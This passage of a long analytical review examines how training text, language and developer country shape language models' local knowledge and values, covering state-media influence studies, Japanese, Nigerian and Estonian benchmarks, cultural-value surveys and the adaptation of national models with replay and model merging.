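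Countries without a free press also differ from Denmark or Norway in wealth and in how much online text exists in their languages. A model that writes Turkmen badly might give vague answers that a judge mistakes for favourable ones. To test whether the language itself had a general effect, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The pattern mostly disappeared, although answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favourable to China. The main result held with other measures of media freedom, and mostly held with Spanish or Chinese in place of English.

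These checks make it unlikely that language quality explains the whole result, but they can't separate the effect of state media from the effect of missing criticism. The results are also an imperfect measure of support for a government. In most countries, about one question in eight was about an opposition politician, and a favourable answer to that question isn't praise for the government.

*Cross-National Audit*, which covers the newer models, excludes each model's refusals from its analysis. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so their results are based on different sets of questions.

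### Three conditions for strong influence

Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution will influence models most under three conditions:

1. It produces a critical mass of text of a particular kind.
2. It expresses its key ideas in consistent wording.
3. Its language is scarce in the training text and mostly confined to one country.

The idea of a critical mass fits the theory of mixture weights, in which a model learns nothing about a fact that is too rare, but the six studies don't show where the threshold lies. In the Llama 2 experiment, the researchers first measured the effect at 6,400 passages, when most of it had already appeared. That stage of training included no other text, so the number of passages needed in a normal mixture could be far higher.

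Consistent wording should help for a similar reason, since a slogan that many pages repeat is worth storing even at a low mixture weight. The third study supports this only indirectly. The scripted articles had a larger effect than an equal amount of other news, but they probably also praised the government more. Researchers could separate the effect of wording from the effect of praise by training one model on the scripts as printed and another on versions that make the same claims in varied words. The varied versions might even work better, as varied wording did for Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies.

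None of the six studies varied how scarce a language was. Chinese is one of the larger languages in Common Crawl but is much scarcer in mostly English corpora like Llama 2's.

The researchers also tested whether it matters that a language's speakers live mostly in one country. They asked models in 56 languages at what age a child should get each dose of various vaccines, and compared the answers with official schedules in 59 countries. They focused on the 487 cases in which a country's timing differs from the American one. They estimated that GPT-4o would give the official local timing 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and 17% of the time for a country with 98%.

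Because this test did not involve propaganda, it suggests that health agencies and other institutions can influence models in the same way. But a language spoken in one country also makes it easier to infer where the user lives, so the higher score could come from a better guess about the country rather than a stronger influence from its text. Even 17% is low, and the most common answer across all the languages was the American schedule.

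## Comparing existing models by language, country and developer

Few researchers can afford to train a large model from scratch, let alone two that differ only in their training text. They can instead test models that developers have already built, including the largest ones, and look for patterns. This design is observational, and its weakness is that finished models differ in many ways. If a Japanese model answers more questions about Japan correctly than an American one, the cause could be its Japanese text, its size or its post-training. Testing more models helps separate these causes only if they vary independently, which they often don't.

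### Thirty-five models in Japanese and English

*Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (Saito, Mizuki and colleagues, 2024) compared 35 models on 19 benchmarks in Japanese and English. All were base models, which rules out post-training as a cause of differences between them. Some were mostly English, some multilingual and some Japanese. Developers had built the Japanese models either by continuing an English model's pretraining on 18 to 175 billion tokens of Japanese or by training a model from scratch on 130 to 1,050 billion.

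Several pairs of benchmarks test the same skill in English and Japanese. Across the 35 models, scores in the two languages correlated at 0.91 for school and university subjects, 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.98 for writing code. A model that is good at arithmetic in English is therefore almost always good at it in Japanese, even if it was trained on little Japanese text. The Japanese tests are mostly translations, and the shared questions could inflate the correlations, but Saito and colleagues estimate that the effect is negligible. On the arithmetic test, the choice of questions would typically move a score by about 3 points, while the models' scores had a standard deviation of about 25 points.

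Models that scored higher on most of the English tests, however, tended to score slightly lower on NIILC, a quiz about Japan based on Japanese Wikipedia.

Saito and colleagues then used principal component analysis to summarize the 19 scores with a few uncorrelated factors, each a weighted combination of the scores. The first factor, which captures the most variation between models, accounted for 65% of it. This factor reflected nearly all the tests about equally, so it works as a measure of general ability. The second factor, which captures the most of the remaining variation, accounted for 15% of the total and came mainly from two quizzes about Japan and a test of translation from English into Japanese. The models lowest and highest on this second factor differed by about 40 percentage points on NIILC.

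To see where each factor comes from, the researchers calculated how much computation each model had spent on each language. The usual estimate of training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Leaving out the constant, they defined the compute for language l as

N × D_l

where D_l counts only the tokens in that language. A model with 8 billion parameters and 100 billion Japanese tokens has a Japanese compute of 8 × 10²⁰. The correlations below use the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase counts the same.

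| Factor | English compute | Japanese compute | Compute for all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 0.92 | Weak | 0.94 |
| Knowledge of Japan and translation into Japanese | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

The 0.78 correlation is good evidence that knowledge of Japan comes mainly from Japanese text. The second factor's 0.16 correlation with English compute is less informative than it looks, because the method makes the two factors uncorrelated. The first factor already follows English compute closely, so the second could hardly have correlated with English compute at more than about 0.4.

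Saito and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 20 models trained from scratch and found similar factors and correlations, so the result doesn't depend on the models that started out as English ones.

The compute measure multiplies model size by the amount of Japanese text, so it can't show whether a developer would gain more from a larger model or from more Japanese text. It also treats all Japanese tokens as equal. But both quizzes draw on Japanese Wikipedia, so a few extra passes through it might raise scores more than the same number of tokens from Japanese shopping sites. The study didn't test values or defaults.

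### Newer Japanese models

The 35 models date from 2024 or earlier, and Japanese developers' models did less well in later comparisons. Kiyomaru, Sugiyama and colleagues ran a website where users compared two models' answers in Japanese and voted for the better one. After about seven months and 1,498 votes, multilingual models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 were ahead of the Japanese models. *YOMI-Bench* (2026) tested models on rhyming and on the pronunciation of kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese. Commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than four models specialised in Japanese.

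The second result can be consistent with Saito and colleagues' findings, even though reading kanji should depend on Japanese text, because the four Japanese models had only about 7 to 13 billion parameters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Japanese model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion Japanese tokens, while a commercial model has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, 3% of them Japanese. The commercial model has seen less Japanese text but has used about 23 times as much compute on it.

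Japanese models may still do relatively well on knowledge of Japan. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2025) had people judge models' answers to questions about Japanese culture, such as the size of a *shinsho* (a Japanese paperback format). LLM-jp-3, from a project based at the institute, averaged 2.69, GPT-4 2.65 and the Chinese model Qwen2.5-72B 2.28. NII calls these results informal, and it used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so LLM-jp-3 had only matched a two-year-old model. The size of LLM-jp-3's lead over GPT-4 also depended heavily on the judge, rising from 0.04 with human judges to 0.46 with a language model.

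Overall rankings can hide this kind of knowledge. Swallow LLM, a project at the Institute of Science Tokyo, ranked its own Japanese models poorly on its leaderboard for post-trained models. It says this is partly because the models weren't trained for long reasoning, and partly because the leaderboard includes only two tests of knowledge, while the models focus on the Japanese language and facts about Japan.

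### Separating a question's language from its country

Nigeria is harder to study this way than Japan because Nigerians write in English as well as in several local languages. A model's wrong answer to a Yorùbá question about Nigeria could come from weak Yorùbá or from a missing fact.

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, separated these causes by varying a question's language and its country independently. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics, such as the country's fertility rate. Each question exists in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, and in versions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The questions name the country, so they test local knowledge rather than defaults. These are the average scores of eight models:

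| Questions about | In English | In Pidgin | In Hausa | In Igbo | In Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 17.5% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| The UK | 49.2% | 44.9% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| The US | 50.2% | 44.2% | 35.1% | 33.5% | 26.6% |

In English, the models scored about 30 percentage points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the UK or US. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores by 9 points for Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points for the UK and US. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is the larger problem for Nigerian users. They also point out that when the language changes, a model can lose only the facts it knows. As a share of the models' correct answers in English, though, the drop was similar for all three countries: 44% for Nigeria and the UK, and 47% for the US.

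Writing answers in Nigerian languages such as Yorùbá wasn't the models' main difficulty. When the researchers kept the questions in these languages but asked for answers in English, average scores changed by less than 2 points in each language. The main difficulty may have been reading the questions, since the models did better when the questions were in English.

The newest models had the same gap. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 scored 66% to 79% on the UK and US in English but 28% or 29% on Nigeria.

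The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers collected the facts. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from a single report on a 2024 health survey. For the UK and US, an AI research assistant found the official figures and the question writers checked them. The figures an AI assistant can find may also be the ones that websites repeat most often, which would make the UK and US questions easier.

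Afolabi and colleagues argue that the survey's recent date doesn't explain the models' poor results, because the models did no better on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census. But only three questions concern that census, too few to rule out the date as a cause.

They also argue that a country's prominence online can't explain the gap, since models are as accurate about the UK as about the US, which has a much larger online presence. That doesn't follow if a model learns a fact only when it appears often enough in the training data, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies. British statistics could already be above that threshold, so that extra American text adds little, while Nigerian statistics fall below it.

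*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) also varied language and country separately, using multiple-choice questions about the wars, leaders, monuments and national parks of nine countries. The models mostly scored higher in European languages than in Hindi, Japanese or Chinese. They did not consistently score higher on Western countries, and some did better on India, China and Japan than on Germany or Spain. The models usually did best on a country when asked in a language other than its own. GPT-4 correctly located 97% of national parks when asked in English and 60% when asked in Chinese.

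Some of the low scores reflect language problems more than missing facts. Mixtral, a French model, picked the right birth year for 89% of leaders in English but only 9% in Hindi. Random guessing among the four options would have scored about 25%, so in Hindi the model was probably failing to answer in the right form. Most of the models are now several years old. The lists also came from English Wikipedia, which favours facts already written about in English.

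### Fifty-four countries and two Nigerian models

How much a model knows about a country also depends on the kind of fact. Afolabi and colleagues wrote 6,689 English questions about all 54 African countries and tested Claude Opus 5 on them. It correctly answered 98% of the questions about politics and 96% of those about culture, but only 26% of those about statistics. Its overall accuracy was 40%. By country, accuracy ranged from 29% for Chad to 58% for Morocco, and was 36% for Nigeria.

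The questions about politics and culture were mostly on well-known subjects such as capitals, leaders and landmarks, so the high scores don't show that the model knows everyday customs. Models do poorly on statistics outside Africa too. Afolabi and colleagues cite a study of American counties in which models got 57% of narrative questions right but less than 16% of numerical ones. They suggest that models rarely learn official figures because these mostly appear in tables in PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. If so, adding more Nigerian newspapers to the training data would do little for these questions, and having the model look up the tables when a user asks would work better.

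Two of the eight models in the main test, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama, were adaptations of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Nigeria's communications ministry helped develop N-ATLaS, which supports Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. AfroLlama covers several African languages but not Igbo. On Nigerian facts in English, N-ATLaS scored 15% and AfroLlama 11%. N-ATLaS scored 12% in Hausa but only 6% in Igbo, although its developers had used about the same number of training examples for both languages.

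Afolabi and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to Nigerian languages doesn't supply Nigerian knowledge. However, N-ATLaS averaged 9.2% across the four Nigerian languages, the same as Qwen3, which has 235 billion parameters, and more than Mistral Large 3, which scored 6.2%. The adaptation may have made up for much of the difference in size. The study didn't include the original Llama 3, from which N-ATLaS was adapted, so its results don't show whether the adaptation helped, hurt or had no effect.

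### Does the developer's country matter?

Afolabi and colleagues did not find that models know more about their developers' own country, as would be expected if developers favoured text from home. The three American models scored 1 point higher, 8 points lower and 7 points higher on the US than on the UK. In English, the American models outscored the Chinese and European ones on Nigeria, the UK and the US, so they were probably just more capable.

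Studies of models' values have reached different conclusions. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, using 200 prompts about individualism and respect for hierarchy. In one, an engineer called Meiling must choose between a project that could make her career and helping her team meet a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to protect most of her time for the project, while ERNIE Bot told her to put the team first. On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and −1.05 for acceptance of hierarchy. ERNIE Bot scored −0.89 and 0.76. On an index from 0 to 1 of how closely a model matches a country, GPT-4's individualism scored 0.91 for the US and ERNIE Bot's scored 0.85 for China.

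The differences are large, but the study compares only two models, so any other difference between them could be the cause. The researchers asked each question only once, at a setting that lets answers vary from run to run. They also don't specify which Chinese model they used, giving only ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen as examples.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, got nearly the opposite result. They gave eight models a 24-question survey based on the work of Geert Hofstede, who scored national cultures on six dimensions. Each model answered 50 times as "an average person", with no country named. The prompts therefore tested which country's average person the model assumes. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the differences on the six dimensions, so lower means closer:

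| Model | Distance from the US | Distance from China | Individualism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 52 | 258 | 104 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98 | 314 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 237 | 78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 108 | 223 | 77 |
| GPT-4 | 195 | 121 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 | 181 | 145 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 114 | 161 | 26 |
| Mistral Large | 192 | 218 | 7 |

DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, had the scores closest to those of the US, while two American models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were closer to China than to the US. Even when the prompt said the person was from China, DeepSeek V3.1 remained 180 points from the Chinese scores.

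These distances depend partly on which models were tested. The formulas include constants that put the midpoint of the whole range of scores at 50, so adding one model with extreme answers could shift every score and every distance from a country. Differences between two models don't depend on the constants, but they are equally hard to reconcile with the idea that models share their developers' culture. Both DeepSeek models scored higher on individualism than all five American models. However, the prompts were in English, which may itself have suggested an English-speaking person.

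Both studies tested GPT-4, but one found it strongly American and the other found it closer to China. One study asked for advice on dilemmas, the other asked for ratings from 1 to 5, and they may have used different versions of GPT-4. Neither study can settle whether the developer's country matters, because their results for the same model differ so much.

The answer may also depend on the subject. The researchers who studied Chinese state media found that a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, gave more favourable answers about China than its American rivals did. A model could easily combine American attitudes to work with favourable views of the Chinese government.

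### The insulation hypothesis

*Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026) offers a way to reconcile such results, proposing that the developer's country shapes a model only if the model's training text contains little Western writing. On this account, ERNIE Bot reflects Chinese values because it learned mostly from Chinese text, while models that also learn from a great deal of Western text take on Western assumptions wherever their developers are. This fits studies that found Indian models no closer to Indian values than their base models were.

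Shahid compared GPT-4 with Falcon3-7B, a model from Abu Dhabi whose training text included Arabic. Each had 140 conversations in English about the Middle East. Another model, Claude, scored the replies from 0 to 3 on seven habits that the critic Edward Said had described in Western writing about the region, such as treating its people as passive. Falcon, the regional model, showed more of these habits, averaging 2.18 to GPT-4's 1.73.

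Falcon is also far smaller, and small models tend to generalise more crudely. Shahid acknowledges this and puts more trust in a tendency common to both models, which scored 2.58 and 2.49 for treating Western theories as neutral analysis. The similar scores could come from Western text in both training sets, but they could also come from how Claude scored the models, since no independent human coders checked the results.

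A larger problem is that neither model was insulated from Western-dominated text. The test can show that a regional developer isn't enough to remove these habits, but not that insulation would remove them. The evidence for the effect of insulation comes from ERNIE Bot, whose training text is not public. Shahid also writes that every model capable of using English must draw on Western-dominated text. By that standard ERNIE Bot isn't insulated either, because it can use English.

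Other evidence suggests that Chinese news can shift a model's answers without replacing the Western text in its training data. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, a little scripted Chinese news at the end of training shifted the answers of Llama 2, a mostly English model.

A graded version of the hypothesis seems more plausible. In the two-factor formula, a country's influence depends on its share of the text relevant to a question, and complete insulation is the case where that share is 100%. Chinese writers probably supply much of the text about Chinese leaders in a model like DeepSeek, but much less of the text about careers and bosses. This would explain how such a model could praise the government in Beijing and still answer a survey about work the way Americans do. It's only a guess, because DeepSeek's corpus isn't public.

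Researchers could test whether the share of local text in pretraining data affects a model's answers to a values survey by comparing models of similar size with known and very different shares. Some of the Japanese models that Saito and colleagues collected would be suitable because their developers trained them from scratch, mostly on Japanese text, and published the token counts.

### What a developer's country leaves out

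Knowing that a model is called Japanese or Chinese tells you little about its training text. *JBE-QA* (2025), a test based on the Japanese bar exam, evaluates several models specialised in Japanese. One of them, ABEJA-V2, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and two Swallow models are versions of Meta's Llama. According to ABCI, a Japanese public computing facility, a newer Swallow model is based on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Its developers continued pretraining it on 400 billion tokens, which included English, code and mathematics as well as Japanese. A comparison by developer's country would count all four models as Japanese.

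A model pretrained in Japan can still get its habits as an assistant from elsewhere. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that the LLM-jp project pretrained itself. For post-training, the project had gpt-oss-120b, an American model, write the reasoning and final answers for most of the example conversations, and kept only examples that gpt-oss-120b itself gave top marks. In the next stage, gpt-oss-120b judged which of LLM-jp-4's answers were better. If LLM-jp-4 gave American answers to a survey, they might come from this post-training rather than from its Japanese pretraining text.

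In a small trial before post-training, one set of training settings gave better results in Japanese and another in English. The developers chose the settings that did better in English because the improvement was larger.

Token counts by language can also mislead because Japanese text may not come from Japan. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Japanese model trained partly on text translated from English. Its developers report that this did not reduce its knowledge of Japanese idioms, civics, geography and history. But a translated American web page adds as much to the Japanese token count as an equally long page by a Japanese historian, and it probably teaches the model much less about Japan.

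Outsiders can't make even this rough count for GPT-4, Claude or ERNIE Bot. Saito and colleagues, who collected token counts from official sources, could include only 27 of their 35 models in the English comparison and 25 in the Japanese one. Researchers who rely on the developer's country use it as a substitute for a corpus they can't inspect.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing models that share a history. A base model and its chat version have the same pretraining text, so any difference between them must come from post-training. A national model and the foreign model it started from have the same size and original corpus, so any difference between them must come from what the national developer added.

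## National models: what local text adds and what it costs

Most developers of national models start from a foreign model because pretraining a new one is expensive. Meta's Llama 3.1 models took 39.3 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026). The pretraining run that turned an existing European model into a Portuguese one took about 20,000 hours.

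Governments and companies want their own models for several reasons. Drayson, who adapted a model for Britain, argues that relying on a few foreign companies puts a country's data and security at risk and leaves its culture poorly represented. *Krutrim LLM* (Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues, 2025) points out that Indian languages supply 1% of Common Crawl although India has 18% of the world's people. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the publisher Thomson Reuters adapted a Chinese model so that it could control its costs, its private data and the model's values.

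These developers mostly report success, but they also chose the tests. An independent study of Indian models reached a much less encouraging result.

### Portugal: 5.8 billion tokens from a web archive

Brazil produces far more Portuguese text than Portugal, and most models lean towards Brazilian Portuguese. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes a publicly funded model built to write European Portuguese. The team started from EuroLLM-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model for European languages, and changed the last phase of its pretraining.

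Their local text came from Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive. They copied 195 terabytes from it and removed every site with an address ending in .br, Brazil's country code. Then they filtered out pages in other languages, duplicates and low-quality text, which left 5.8 billion tokens. Some Brazilian writing probably remained, because Brazilians also publish on .com sites.

The new last phase had four parts:

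40 billion (EuroLLM's original mixture) + 60 billion (further text, with more code) + 1.4 billion (synthetic long documents) + 5.8 billion (archive) = 107.2 billion tokens

5.8 ÷ 107.2 ≈ 5.4%

EuroLLM's mixture already covered several European languages, so the total share of Portuguese was probably higher than 5.4%.

The researchers then post-trained AMALIA in two steps, fine-tuning followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. They compared it with the post-trained versions of other models, including Google's Gemma 3 12B, and asked every question in Portuguese:

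| Test | EuroLLM-9B | AMALIA, fine-tuned | AMALIA, final | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing European Portuguese on request | 70.5 | 91.3 | 95.9 | 88.3 |
| Choosing the European word over the Brazilian one | 58.6 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 21.4 |
| Portuguese school exams (multiple choice) | 55.2 | 63.1 | 68.4 | 81.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU, translated) | 52.7 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 68.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K, translated) | 52.5 | 58.8 | 52.4 | 79.2 |

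Gemma's default differs from what it can do. It wrote European Portuguese well when the researchers asked for it. They also gave it 70 sentences with a choice between a European and a Brazilian word, without saying which country they meant. One was about a railway station, and the choice was between *comboios* and *trem*, the European and Brazilian words for trains. Gemma picked the European word in only 15 of the 70. AMALIA picked it in 47, so its default had moved towards Portugal, but it still chose the Brazilian word about a third of the time.

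The pattern is different on the school exams, where Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B had the highest score, 82.8, although it scored only 18.9 for writing European Portuguese. The exams cover mathematics, Portuguese, history, geography, biology and geology, and philosophy, and much of that material is the same in any country. A Portuguese student revising for a biology exam might therefore do better with Gemma or Qwen, but AMALIA would be the better choice for writing a letter to a Lisbon newspaper.

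It isn't clear how much of AMALIA's improvement came from the archive. The final step of post-training, which didn't change the pretraining text, accounts for 4.6 of the 25.4 points AMALIA gained over EuroLLM in writing, 5.3 of the 13.2 points on the exams, and more than half of the gain on MMLU. The fine-tuning before that step probably contributed too. About a sixth of the fine-tuning text was in Portuguese, and nearly all of that came from machine translation or another model, mainly the larger Gemma 3 27B.

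Giving the original EuroLLM the same post-training as AMALIA would show what the new pretraining phase added. That phase also contained much more code and many more long documents than EuroLLM's original pretraining, so measuring the archive's contribution would require another run without it.

Fine-tuning for European Portuguese doesn't always help. Gervásio, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that another team fine-tuned for European Portuguese, scored 24.7 for writing in it, while the original Llama scored 27.8. Gervásio also chose the European word less often.

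The tests can't show what AMALIA lost in other languages, because Simplício and colleagues tested it only in Portuguese.

### Estonia: gains and losses before post-training

Estonian researchers measured both sides of the trade-off, and they did so before post-training, which removes one of the doubts about AMALIA. Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026), in *EstLLM*, continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of 35.7 billion tokens:

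| Part of the mixture | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 8.6 billion | 24% |
| Mathematics | 9.5 billion | 27% |
| Web documents with added instructions | 7.4 billion | 21% |
| English | 6.9 billion | 19% |
| Code | 3.3 billion | 9% |

Meta doesn't publish Llama's training text, so the researchers couldn't reuse it. They used public collections of similar material, including English text written by another model. Before the main run, they trained Llama on a further 12 billion tokens, only 5% of them Estonian, to make the change in training data less abrupt.

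They also trained a version on the Estonian text alone. These are the scores of the base models:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | After the mixture | After Estonian only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian trivia | 30.0 | 44.9 | 45.6 |
| Estonian national exams | 44.7 | 57.0 | 54.6 |
| Estonian grammar | 65.8 | 87.5 | 72.1 |
| English general knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 64.9 | 62.7 | 50.2 |
| English reading comprehension | 87.3 | 87.0 | 78.6 |
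| Translation from English into Estonian | 13.5 | 28.1 | 34.3 |
| Translation from Estonian into English | 33.7 | 36.8 | 18.1 |

(The translation scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.)

Trained on the mixture, Llama gained about 15 points on Estonian trivia and lost about 2 on English general knowledge, which is a good trade for an Estonian user. Trained without the English, code and mathematics, it lost almost 15 points on English general knowledge, with no clear benefit to trivia. The Estonian-only model was also much worse at Estonian grammar than the mixture model, even though both were trained on the same Estonian corpus.

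The mixture also gave the model far more training in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replay. The researchers had already used all their Estonian text and couldn't make the runs equally long without repeating it. People also noticed less difference than the benchmarks showed. In a study with 74 Estonian-speaking students, the post-trained version of the mixed model was better at following a series of instructions, but the students showed no clear overall preference for it.

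More Estonian text wasn't always better. In Estonian-only trials, the 8.6-billion-token national corpus raised the average score on Estonian tests to 62.2. FineWeb-2, a web collection with 15.9 billion Estonian tokens, raised it to 61.3, and a 19.1-billion-token collection that the researchers assembled raised it only to 59.6. The researchers found many badly machine-translated websites in FineWeb-2. The national corpus includes literature and academic writing as well as web pages.

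Repeating the national corpus helped little. The trivia score was 44.9 after one pass, 46.9 after two and 46.3 after three. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, but they trained their models from scratch. Llama had already learned general patterns of language and some Estonian, so repeating the text may have helped it less.

A model's initial skill in Estonian was a poor predictor of its skill after adaptation. Apertus 8B, whose pretraining text was about 40% non-English, averaged 63.6 on the Estonian tests before adaptation, compared with 54.0 for Llama. After similar training, Apertus reached 68.0 and Llama 69.5.

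### Recovering what post-training lost

Turning the Estonian model into an assistant brought new losses. The researchers fine-tuned it on mostly English examples, then on English data showing which answers were preferred. It averaged 63.3 on six English tests, compared with 68.8 for Meta's own assistant version of Llama. The two assistants had different post-training, so the Estonian text can explain only part of this gap.

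Dorkin and colleagues recovered more than half of the difference by merging models, which means combining their parameters arithmetically. They subtracted the base Llama's parameters from those of Meta's assistant and added half of the result to the Estonian assistant:

merged model = Estonian assistant + 0.5 × (Llama assistant − Llama base)

The subtraction is meant to isolate what Meta's post-training taught the model. After the merge, the English average rose to 66.5, and the model followed English instructions and solved maths problems as well as Meta's assistant did. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it still scored only 36.4 in English, compared with 52.4 for Meta's assistant.

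The merge also raised the average on Estonian tests from 57.6 to 63.9, although Meta's assistant was poor at Estonian. Most of this improvement can't be new knowledge of Estonia, because the trivia score barely changed (from 42.5 to 42.9) while the exam score rose from 50.9 to 63.3. The model may have become better at reasoning and at answering in the right format.

In an Estonian website's public vote, the merged model shared the top rank with DeepSeek-V3, a model more than 80 times its size. But the merged model had received only 110 votes, so its true position is uncertain. The researchers also had no established test of Estonian culture. Trivia and exams cover some local facts, but nobody checked whether the model had learned Estonian customs or now assumed its users were Estonian.

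### How much old text to keep

Replay limits forgetting because errors on the old text still count, but developers' reports give quite different shares for it:

| Model | Text or examples for replay | Share of the training mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter-N | The starting model's own answers and its earlier post-training data | About 22% of examples |
| Krutrim | The model's original pretraining text | 25% as a starting point |
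| Thomson | A separate collection of general text | About a third |
| EstLLM | Public English, code, maths and instructions | About 76% |

Kallappa and colleagues pretrained Krutrim, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2 trillion tokens, including hundreds of billions in Indian languages, and later continued its pretraining to add languages and knowledge. As a rule of thumb, they suggest starting with 25% original and 75% new text and adjusting the proportions if the model forgets too much. They don't report trying other proportions.

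Human raters preferred the answers of the Krutrim model that had gone through continued pretraining. In English, Krutrim averaged 0.569 on 16 tests, slightly above the 0.552 of Llama 2's chat version. Llama 2 is a different model, so this comparison doesn't show whether continued pretraining weakened Krutrim's English. To measure that, the researchers would have had to compare Krutrim's English scores before and after continued pretraining.

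The Thomson team found that even with replay, their model lost abilities it had gained in post-training. The model is for lawyers, tax advisers and journalists rather than for one country, but it too had to learn specialised material without losing general skills. The team started from Qwen3.5-397B, which Alibaba had already post-trained, and continued its pretraining on 200 billion tokens. About a third were professional documents, a third synthetic text based on those documents, and a third general text for replay.

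The team tried training on fewer tokens and lowering the learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the parameters smaller. Both changes reduced forgetting, but they reduced the professional gains by about as much. Chen, Parker and colleagues compared many combinations of training and merging. They got the best results on both professional and general tests by training hard on the new text, then averaging the model's parameters with those of the earlier version, with a fairly small weight on the new parameters.

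After further post-training, the model averaged 78.4 on legal tests, compared with 73.3 for Qwen, and 76.7 on general tests, compared with 73.5. Scores fell in coding, from 43.9 to 39.9, and in factual accuracy, from 76.2 to 73.7, though the team describes coding as the only area with mild forgetting.

Merging isn't a dependable substitute for replay either. When the Estonian researchers averaged their adapted base model with the original Llama, some scores improved, but translation got worse and human judges saw no benefit. They dropped that merge and kept only the one that added Meta's post-training.

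Drayson made Jupiter-N, the British model, by post-training Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, without continued pretraining. The training data included Welsh parliamentary and legal translations, Welsh conversations, computing tasks and advice about British customs. Marek and colleagues had found that text a model generates itself can work about as well as real replay data, and Drayson used a good deal of it. Accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on one Welsh test, which had only 50 questions, and from 56% to 61% on another. The score on English maths problems stayed at about 94%.

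A Chinese model wrote the advice about British customs from a database of social norms, and this advice made up about 0.2% of the training tokens. The report is evidence that post-training can improve a model's Welsh, but not that it can make a model more British, because the main results include no test of British customs.

These reports don't establish a single best replay share, because their starting models, new text and stages of training differ. Drayson tested Jupiter-N's replay share on a 4-billion-parameter model, and the Thomson team worked out its mixture on 8-billion-parameter models. Both then used the results for far larger models, where a different share might have worked better. The share of text outside the target language can also differ from the replay share. In EstLLM, 76% of the mixture was not Estonian, but none of it was known to come from Llama's original training text,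 and the mathematics was included partly to teach new skills.

### An independent test of Indian models

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested six models built for India and six built for general use. The Indian models were Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, AryaBhatta and Gajendra, with 7 to 24 billion parameters. The general models were GPT-4o and five open models similar in size to the Indian ones.

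To test knowledge, the researchers used 46 multiple-choice questions about India and 20 about the United States from CulturalBench, a collection that people familiar with each culture had checked. One question asks which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey (Hanuman). For four of the Indian models, the researchers could also test the model that the developers had started from:

| Starting model and Indian version | Correct on India | Correct on the US |
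|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → AryaBhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only AryaBhatta's score on India improved, and its score on the United States fell by more. Sarvam-M scored highest among the Indian models, but slightly below the French model it was built from.

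The small number of questions makes most of these changes hard to interpret. There are only 46 questions about India, so each is worth just over 2 percentage points, and Sarvam-M's drop and AryaBhatta's gain each amount to about one question. The researchers report both changes as statistically significant, but they got that result by asking every question 120 times with the answers in different orders. This measures a model's performance on these 46 questions precisely, but not how it would do on others. Gajendra's drop of 12 points is more convincing because it equals five or six questions.

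All 12 models did better on the United States than on India. The two sets of questions may not be equally hard, so this gap is weaker evidence than the change from each starting model to its Indian version.

In a second test, the models answered questions about whether someone had behaved acceptably in a social situation. When the question named only the country, Sarvam-M answered 35% of the questions about India correctly, compared with 61% for Mistral. In one scenario, a guest in India passes the salt with only her left hand. Mistral correctly answered that this was unacceptable, while Sarvam-M answered that it was acceptable.

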